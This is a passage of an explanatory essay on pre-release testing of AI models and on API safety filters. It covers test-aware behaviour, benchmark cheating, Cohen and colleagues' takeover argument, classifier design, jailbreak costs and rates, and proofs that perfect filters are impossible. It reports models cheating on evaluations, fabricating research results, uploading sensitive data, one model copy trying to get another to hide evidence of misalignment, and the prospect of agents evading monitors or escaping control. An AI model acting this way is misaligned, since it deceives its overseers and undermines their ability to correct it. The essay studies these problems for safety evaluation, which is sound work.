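A screen is therefore much better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it has not. One clear success in a realistic test can show that it has. Showing that it has not takes either a huge number of trials or a reason to believe that the model lacks something it would need. Failing a simple early test can provide that reason. As models improve, they fail fewer of these tests, and developers have to rely more on tests that take more time and work.

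### Weak elicitation

The arithmetic applies to a model with one particular set of instructions and tools, and further training can change the result. ARC Evals compared an early version of GPT-4 with the one OpenAI launched, which it had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful. The launched version completed three more of ARC's 12 tasks, although OpenAI hadn't aimed the fine-tuning at any of them.

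In a 20-step project like the one described earlier, better tools that raise the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% raise the chance of finishing from about 1% to about 12%. A developer may have a few dozen people testing the model for a few weeks, while a public release lets a very large number of people look for such improvements for as long as the model stays available.

Testers can partly check whether they have found the limit of a model's abilities. If scores are still rising with each round of effort when time runs out, they have not found it, and the safety margin should be wider. If several teams work separately and all stop making progress at the same level, that is stronger evidence that the model can't go further, though they may all have missed the same technique. An outside group that cannot fine-tune the model can learn little about what someone who steals the weights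 could do with it.

### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation assumes that the model will do its best, or at least behave as it would anywhere else, but a model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

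Newer figures are harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise them without writing this down, a possibility OpenAI raises in its documentation. In different tests, METR saw the model show substantial awareness of its situation and reason about the test environment, which makes the first, more reassuring explanation less likely.

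Test recognition also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 300 trials without misconduct, only 60 then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its rate of misconduct in ordinary use rises from 1% to about 5%. Testers who don't know how often the model recognises a test cannot calculate this bound.

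OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real requests, a method it calls deployment simulation. Researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model answer instead. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

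Tests can easily miss rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in one of every 400 tasks on average has a 47% chance of completing 300 trials without an incident, while 10,000 tasks would produce about 25 incidents. Replaying users' conversations with an earlier model is a good way to find such behavior, but people used that model for things it could do, so their conversations may give the new model few chances to show capabilities the old one lacked.

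### Cheating and tasks that run out

Cheating caused a more basic problem when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

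METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest. A rule against releasing models with a horizon above 40 hours would have allowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method and blocked it under either of the others. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

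Neither counting cheating as failure nor counting it as success suits a decision about release. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do honest software work. But a model that finds and exploits a fault in its test environment has shown some of the skill an attacker needs, and a safety screen should not score that as inability. Counting it as success credits the model with solving a problem when it only found the answer. Leaving those attempts out removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks. A better method would record the cheating separately, as evidence of the model's ability to attack computers and its propensity to cheat, but this still wouldn't show how well the model does on long tasks without cheating.

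METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This inference is reasonable, but it makes the outside test depend partly on the developer's figures and on a trend, which is least useful when a model departs from it.

Tighter instructions may reduce cheating without ending it. Barnes has pointed to Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which used forbidden shortcuts on 35% of impossible tasks even when told to say if a task was infeasible and not to write code just to pass the tests.

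A set of tasks can become too easy long before cheating becomes a problem. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded several widely used tests, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them and that more demanding tests of agents are urgently needed. Very few of METR's tasks are long enough to separate the best models. Harder tasks take longer to write and check, and their writers must anticipate more ways of cheating, since a capable agent will look in places where a weaker one would not.

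### Tests that do harm

ARC Evals protected outsiders by keeping a person in charge of its agents. In its password-stealing task, the researchers used a volunteer as the target, did not let agents email anyone outside the organisation, and put no fake login page online. This supervision works when an agent takes a few dozen slow steps but becomes impractical when hundreds of agents run for days.

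The 2026 incidents described earlier had different causes. Anthropic could have prevented its three intrusions with a correct setting, and better isolation might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. The case of the UK's AI Security Institute is harder because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. A sealed simulation would have been safer, but the institute would have learned less about how the agents behave with the whole internet available. Testers can build a more convincing simulation, watch the agents more closely or limit what they can reach, but each of these either costs money or makes the test less realistic.

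Publishing a test can do harm too. The developer of Auto-GPT, an early program that let GPT-4 work towards a goal in a loop, said that a description of ARC's test had inspired him. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC acknowledges this but adds that a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway. ARC Evals removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from its 2023 report. Such caution makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test was any good.

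### The argument of Cohen and colleagues

Better testing could probably reduce most of these problems. But in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that testing cannot work at all for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley, defined such an agent in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time.

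The argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent to maximise a reward. If people might withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it, provided it has the opportunity. Cohen's earlier work sets out when he expects an agent to act on this incentive. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, act rationally under uncertainty and not rule out that tampering with its own reward could be worthwhile. It must also not lose too much by experimenting with the reward, and a successful takeover must be possible. Cohen and colleagues extend the concern to other long-term planning agents, since people can interfere with almost any distant goal.

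CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, explains why it is hard to test safely whether such an agent would escape human control if it could. If the tester gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, it might take it and succeed. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well, because it will be allowed into the real world only if it passes the test. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own, restates the problem and compares the agent to a person in a job interview.

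A small calculation shows what happens to the value of a test. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that an agent would escape if it could. A harmless agent always passes the test, while a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

If q is 20%, a pass reduces the chance from 10% to about 2%. If q is 90%, a pass reduces it only to about 9%. If the agent always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many times the agent passes.

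Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. This goes further than withholding a model from the public, because screening would happen before the agent exists. In the interview, Cohen suggested listing the abilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them. He would exempt systems trained with much less computing power, as well as systems that purely imitate people, since he expects even a very good imitation to be only about as capable as a person. He called computing power a crude measure and did not commit to a figure.

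### Objections, and the evidence from 2026

The argument does not apply to much of the screening described so far, because that screening tests for misuse. A tester can check whether a model can help someone break into a network without giving the agent a chance to escape. The model might still do badly on purpose, but the tester can fine-tune it, compare it with similar models and check whether it fails at things it must be able to do. The argument applies most directly to tests of what agents are inclined to do when they act alone. It therefore gives little support to the claim that nobody can test for dangerous coding skill, and much more to the claim that nobody can certify a very capable agent as trustworthy.

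Cohen accepts that a rule based on training would also stop harmless systems. He expects better research to narrow the category, but he is not optimistic that anyone can draw a tight boundary, and he thinks society cannot safely wait for one. Whether this is persuasive depends on how likely one thinks a takeover is. Someone who accepts his conditions will consider a few lost products a small loss, while someone who doubts that trained models pursue reward in his sense will see little reason to ban useful agents.

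The exemption for imitators has also become less useful, because fewer leading systems would qualify. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as a hybrid, technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text. Developers now rely heavily on rewards to train models for programming. Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, so a regulator would also need records of how a developer trained a model, including what the developer rewarded and how long the tasks were.

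Tests have uncovered dangerous tendencies, which is the strongest evidence against Cohen and colleagues' claim that tests would be unlikely to do this for sufficiently capable agents. OpenAI and METR both saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches obvious misconduct would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring internal use of the model and not training it to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning.

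Cohen had already given a reason to doubt this kind of evidence. He said that tricking an agent into revealing itself may work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that sees through the trick. METR's reassurance has the same limit. METR writes that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. On this view, a good test result may not be informative enough to justify release, although a bad one is still informative.

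The intrusions of 2026 support the other half of the dilemma, that realistic tests are dangerous, even with agents far less advanced than the ones Cohen had in mind. The Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to learn how a scorer worked, which is closer to Cohen's concern about tampering with reward than to ordinary theft. But one incident in which the tasks were impossible is weak evidence for a general theory of how advanced agents behave, and the intrusions do not show that the agents wanted to escape human control. They also do not prove that safe and informative tests are impossible, since at least some of them resulted from mistakes.

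There may be ways to build capable agents without the incentive that makes them untestable. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, lists three: imitating people, pessimism and myopia. A pessimistic agent evaluates each action by the worst result that any plausible theory of the world predicts. A myopic agent pursues only the reward within a short episode. In one of his designs, the agent talks to a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. Cohen says these solutions seem to unavoidably make systems less capable, and a company that adopted them when its competitors didn't would risk falling behind. He therefore thinks countries will need to coordinate.

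A regulator could apply the same idea less drastically by keeping the tests but presuming that any agent trained with very large amounts of computation to pursue long tasks for reward has crossed the threshold. The developer would then need a safety case that does not rest on good behaviour in tests alone. Records of the agent's behaviour during months of monitored internal use could supply some of the other evidence. METR says that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade such monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual test before release does not provide.

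## How filters on an API work and how often they fail

Premise 4, that serious harm remains possible when a model above the threshold is released behind a filter, depends partly on how easily people can get past the filter. Since 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and an independent research group have published figures on how often filters fail and how much effort it takes to defeat one.

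### One request, layer by layer

The oldest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a program that will break into a particular company's payroll server. Refusal training needs no extra software and may be enough for a user who simply asks, but it is much weaker against someone who is trying to get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model on kinds of jailbreak attempts that the paper's filters had not been trained on. Without any filter, the model refused only 14% of them.

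A classifier, usually a smaller language model, can also score the request itself. It could stop the payroll request before the main model responds, but its score is based only on the text, and the same words might come from a thief or from a security firm the company hired to test its defences.

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. In chemistry, for example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model generates many forbidden and permitted requests and answers. The researchers then translate, rephrase and disguise these examples and train the classifier to distinguish the forbidden ones from the permitted ones. When a new danger appears, they can rewrite the list and retrain the classifier.

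Another classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a limit. This can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but it can't take back what the user has already read. In Anthropic's 2025 test, one apparent jailbreak turned out to be a programming mistake that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Some answers look harmless until they are read with the question, so Anthropic's later systems use an "exchange classifier", which scores the two together.

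When a classifier fires, the service can refuse the request or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The service sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user of the switch. Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive for honest users, so the developer can let the classifiers fire more often. But an attacker also learns from the notice that the attempt has failed, and the weaker model still has to be safe enough to answer flagged requests.

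The remaining layers act after an exchange is over. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Staff reviewing accounts can notice that a user has had 20 requests blocked in one evening and ban them. Reviewers see far more evidence than a classifier that scores one exchange, but the harmful answer may already have gone out, and a banned user may open another account.

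### Where the developer draws the line

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it fires. To make that choice, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing a program that exploits a flaw, are part of a professional tester's daily work but let attackers do great damage. Low-risk dual uses include scanning systems that anyone can reach, and benign uses include debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, so they should stop the payroll request even if it comes from the hired security firm.

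The filters also block a large fraction of low-risk requests by design, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only tasks that were probably harmless. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but more honest users get a worse answer or none.

Filters can give honest users much worse results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, although the diverted tasks may have been harder. Fable 5's overall score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

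Anthropic at first set the safety margin for biology so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost every query and sent it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% two months later, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. For professional biologists, a filter this broad made the filtered release little different from no release.

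### Why most blocks are mistakes

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate filter is wrong most of the times it blocks a message. Suppose a service receives 100 million messages a day, and 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious messages blocks 990 and misses 10. If it also blocks 0.1% of innocent messages, that adds about 100,000, so only about 1% of the messages it blocks are malicious.

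The table shows how the result changes with the filter. The rates of 0.38% and 0.05% are close to what Anthropic has measured on real traffic, but the share of malicious messages caught is assumed in every case.

| Malicious messages caught | Innocent messages flagged | Malicious messages let through | Innocent messages blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.38% | 10 | 380,000 | 0.3% |
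| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 10 | 50,000 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the developer has made the filter stricter. It lets through one malicious message instead of 10, but it blocks about a million innocent messages a day. A filter that catches 99% of malicious messages would have to block only about one innocent message in 100,000 for half of its blocks to be correct.

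About 99 in 100 of the flagged messages in the original example are innocent, so a company can't ban people for a single flag. It can't easily have people check every flag either, because at two minutes each, 101,000 flags would take about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Counting flags per account works better. If a user sends 100 innocent messages and each has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is about 10%, but the chance of three or more is only about one in 7,000. An attacker who keeps failing will quickly pass three. However, this calculation assumes that every innocent user's messages are equally likely to be flagged. A virologist or a security tester may trigger many flags, and will look much like an attacker until the company finds out who they are.

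### Why attackers try again

A filter that stops 99% of malicious messages doesn't stop 99% of malicious people. If each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Bans change the result because they limit the number of attempts. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of costing the attacker the account. The chance of a success before the ban is then

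0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

or about 17%, however patient the attacker is. With five accounts it rises to about 60%, so monitoring is worth little if a company can't stop people from coming back.

Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same request 100 times will often produce the same result each time, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each refusal gets better at evading the filter.

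Getting one dangerous answer past the filters may also be of little use, because a non-expert who wants to carry out a complex scientific process needs detailed help with most of its steps, from a source reliable enough to trust without checking. A person who needs eight dangerous answers, each with a 1% chance per attempt, would need about 800 attempts on average, which would leave a conspicuous record. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because most later requests then get through, which is why Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

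### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model behind an early version of the classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading program compared their answers with those of an unguarded model. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a report that contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. When the grading required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody answered more than six.

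This early version refused far more harmless requests than later ones. The team then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The low rate of false alarms therefore comes from a different system than the one people spent thousands of hours attacking.

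Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, report on four later systems. Using two stages reduced compute the most. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more, so the first stage can flag many harmless exchanges without refusing them. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing its answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and a weighted average of the two scores decided the outcome. According to the paper, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for topic rather than jailbreaks.

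An attack counted as a high-risk jailbreak if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
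| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly costs less to run, but its gain in security is less certain. If it had been no better than the last generation, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounty and some of the questions changed between tests.

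The rate per attempt also makes the filter look safer than it is. The 198,000 attempts that produced one jailbreak were messages, not attacks, and a jailbreak that works once can work again, so the rate isn't comparable to the one extra successful attack in 10,000 attempts that society could tolerate in the earlier example. Hours of effort are a better measure. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took its discoverer 30 hours. At one jailbreak per 1,736 hours, one person working full time would need about ten months to find one, and a team of ten would need about a month. An attacker on the public service would also have to avoid bans, which presumably wasn't a problem for the testers Anthropic paid.

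None of the testers in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This suggests that a bounty with no winners is better evidence of what its entrants can do than of what the best attackers can do.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions unrelated to weapons. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This loss hinders an attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong. But because the loss varies between jailbreaks, attackers can look for one that reduces accuracy less.

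### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute has attacked models from several companies to test their safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the jailbreaks had begun to take longer to find. For two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts used a publicly known weakness to break the first system but needed a new jailbreak for the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

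The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gave times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, where harmful requests may also be easier to separate from ordinary ones than in fields with more everyday uses. Developers have to strengthen safeguards separately when they release a more capable model, because greater capability does not by itself make a model more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it withstood attack.

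Estimates of how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation reduces the protection that comes from making attackers work for hours, although each automated attempt still costs money and may leave a record.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the dollar cost of jailbreaking a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit to recombine them automatically. Jailbreaks counted as universal if they worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000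 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattack alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

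The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of searching at random with this toolkit. A skilled attacker might pay less, since expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Even at $14,000, the cost would deter casual attackers but not a criminal group that expects to earn millions.

The cheap results also matter for the strong models, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 next. The filter on Fable 5 then protects the public only to the extent that Fable 5 is more useful than Grok 4.5 for the attack.

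### The case for defence in depth

The best argument for filters is that several imperfect ones can be combined, which developers call defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this as stacking safeguards to create redundancy. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

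In practice, the layers' errors are partly independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and a classifier together caught more than either alone. Account review differs more from both because it uses behaviour over weeks instead of the text of one exchange, so it can still catch an attacker who gets past the classifiers.

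Anthropic argues that layers of safeguards can make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, and that monitoring can then stop the successful ones before people use them at scale. Its evidence for Fable 5 is fairly strong on narrowness and difficulty. At launch, it reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period.

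Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a narrow jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Within about two weeks, while a government order kept the model off the market, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

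Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0. The scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases an equally able model with a weaker filter, even though the public is no safer.

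The third part of the argument, that companies will notice successful attacks quickly, has the least published evidence. The bounties, UK AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's figures in dollars measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not how long it stays in use before the company detects it. OpenAI's slow response to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face is discouraging, though monitoring agents inside a company differs from monitoring customers. Tests of monitoring can also mislead. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study in which the choice of test attacks undermined claims that the monitors were reliable.

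In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", and added that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safeguards for the most capable models as "nascent".

Supporters of filtered release can accept all this, because a filter can be worth using even if an expert can bypass it. Whether it is good enough depends on who is likely to attack and how much damage one success does. The filters that have been measured look good against people with little skill or money, who are the largest group a public release reaches. Hundreds of expert hours or tens of thousands of dollars is a small barrier to a state or a well-funded criminal group, so premise 4 holds for those attackers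 whenever a single success would be catastrophic.

UK AISI makes the more modest claim that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to repair software and prepare institutions. The institute cites external estimates that freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If that gap persists, even a filter that never failed would delay the public spread of an ability by less than a year.

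## What a working filter does not stop

Suppose a filter blocks every message that breaks the developer's rules, despite any jailbreak, and passes every other message. It would still have passed Porr's self-help articles, which broke no rule. Premise 4, that serious harm remains possible behind a filter, could therefore hold even for a perfect filter. Whether it does depends on how much harm people can do with messages the rules allow, and on how much of a model's use the filter never inspects.

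### When the harm is in the use

A town council is deciding whether to close a library, and a property company wants the site. One of its employees asks a model for a hundred polite letters in favour of closing it, each from a different point of view. One is from a parent worried about council tax, and another is from a pensioner who prefers the newer branch by the station. The facts in the letters about the library are accurate. The company sends the letters under a hundred invented names, and the council concludes that a hundred residents want the library closed.

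If a filter checks the letters one at a time, nothing in any of them justifies blocking it. Whether a text does harm can depend on who sends it, who receives it and what arrives with it, and a filter can't determine these things from the text. It is less clear that acceptable pieces can add up to severe harm, since a misled council is a local problem, but the risk is greater in computer attacks, where a series of ordinary technical tasks can end in a break-in. The pieces can also come from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that several models can enable misuse together even though each looks safe alone.

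The best reply is that a company can look at many messages together. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is running a deceptive campaign, and letters like these are 1.1 times as common in that customer's traffic as in an honest customer's. One letter is very weak evidence of a campaign. But if each letter is independent evidence, 100 letters multiply the odds by 1.1^100, or about 13,800, which raises the probability of a campaign from 0.001% to about 12%. After 150 letters, it is about 94%.

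But if the customer spreads the hundred letters over ten accounts, the ten letters on each raise the probability to only about 0.003%. This monitoring works only if the company can tell that the accounts belong to the same customer. The company also has only its own records, so if a campaign is split evenly between two companies' models, each company has half the evidence.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of hackers, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got into a small number of these. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each operation. Claude was a commercial model with safeguards, and its training should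 have made it refuse. But the hackers hid their purpose, and many of the individual tasks looked like routine technical work.

Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company worked out how far it extended, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. The model had also hindered the hackers by exaggerating what it had found and reporting passwords that did not work.

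This case shows that monitoring can find a skilled attacker whose requests have passed the other safeguards, but it found this one only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The case can't show how often monitoring works, because nobody can count the campaigns a company misses. Anthropic was the only source for most of the account and published few technical details that outsiders could check. Detection within days or weeks is useful against spying or fraud that continues for months, but much less so against an attack that does all its damage within hours.

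### Proofs about perfect filters

A perfect filter may also be impossible to build. Several groups of computer scientists have published proofs to this effect, but they are easy to overstate.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins by applying Rice's theorem, from 1953, to programs, which language models often write. By this theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a chosen set, unless the set contains every behaviour or none. No filter can therefore correctly classify every program by whether it does something forbidden. For example, a program could test the even numbers above 2 in turn and email an insult to the mayor if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, so a filter that had to classify this program correctly would have to determine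 whether the conjecture is true.

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers, so they offer a second proof for answers of limited length. This proof relies on disguised answers. Two friends might agree that a shopping list beginning with eggs means a surprise party is going ahead, and anyone else who read it would see only groceries. Suppose a model can likewise disguise its answer using any rule that the user chooses and can reverse, and that the filter doesn't know the rule. Any answer that looks acceptable might then be a forbidden one in disguise. If disguised forbidden answers still count as forbidden, the filter must either allow every answer or block them all.

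This proof covers filters that check only the answer. A filter that also checks the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers do, may detect the user asking for a disguise, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their result does not extend to filters that check both. The second proof also assumes that any model can produce a perfect disguise on request, but the jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested made a model much less accurate.

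*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. It proves that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rules forbid. An algorithm can check text against a list of banned phrases, but none can decide which statements of arithmetic are false, or which programs would ever perform some harmful action. When no algorithm can decide what the rules forbid, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

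Making infinitely many mistakes is less serious than it sounds. A real model stops at some maximum length, so it can produce only finitely many texts, and an exact filter exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. The mistakes can also be extremely rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that lets nothing forbidden through and blocks permitted answers less often than that rate. Their proof gives no general method for building one. They also point out that their result covers only an idealised recipient who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it is not a theorem about persuasion.

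A low average error rate offers limited protection against people who look for the errors. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, then the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, who has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $1 per use of the service, no matter how rarely honest customers see a mistake. The theorem does not supply these three quantities, so they have to be measured.

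*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar proof for a guardrail that stands between an agent and a computer and decides which programs may run. It adds that no finite list of banned programs can include every dangerous one. However, a monitor that sees every action as it happens can stop a program when it tries to delete a file, without having to predict from the program's text whether it will try. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact, provided somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop all of them. These conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI's agents, for example, passed messages through an internal service that nobody had meant them to use that way. A list of actions also doesn't help when the harm lies in what an agent writes, as with the library letters.

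### Information that leaks across answers

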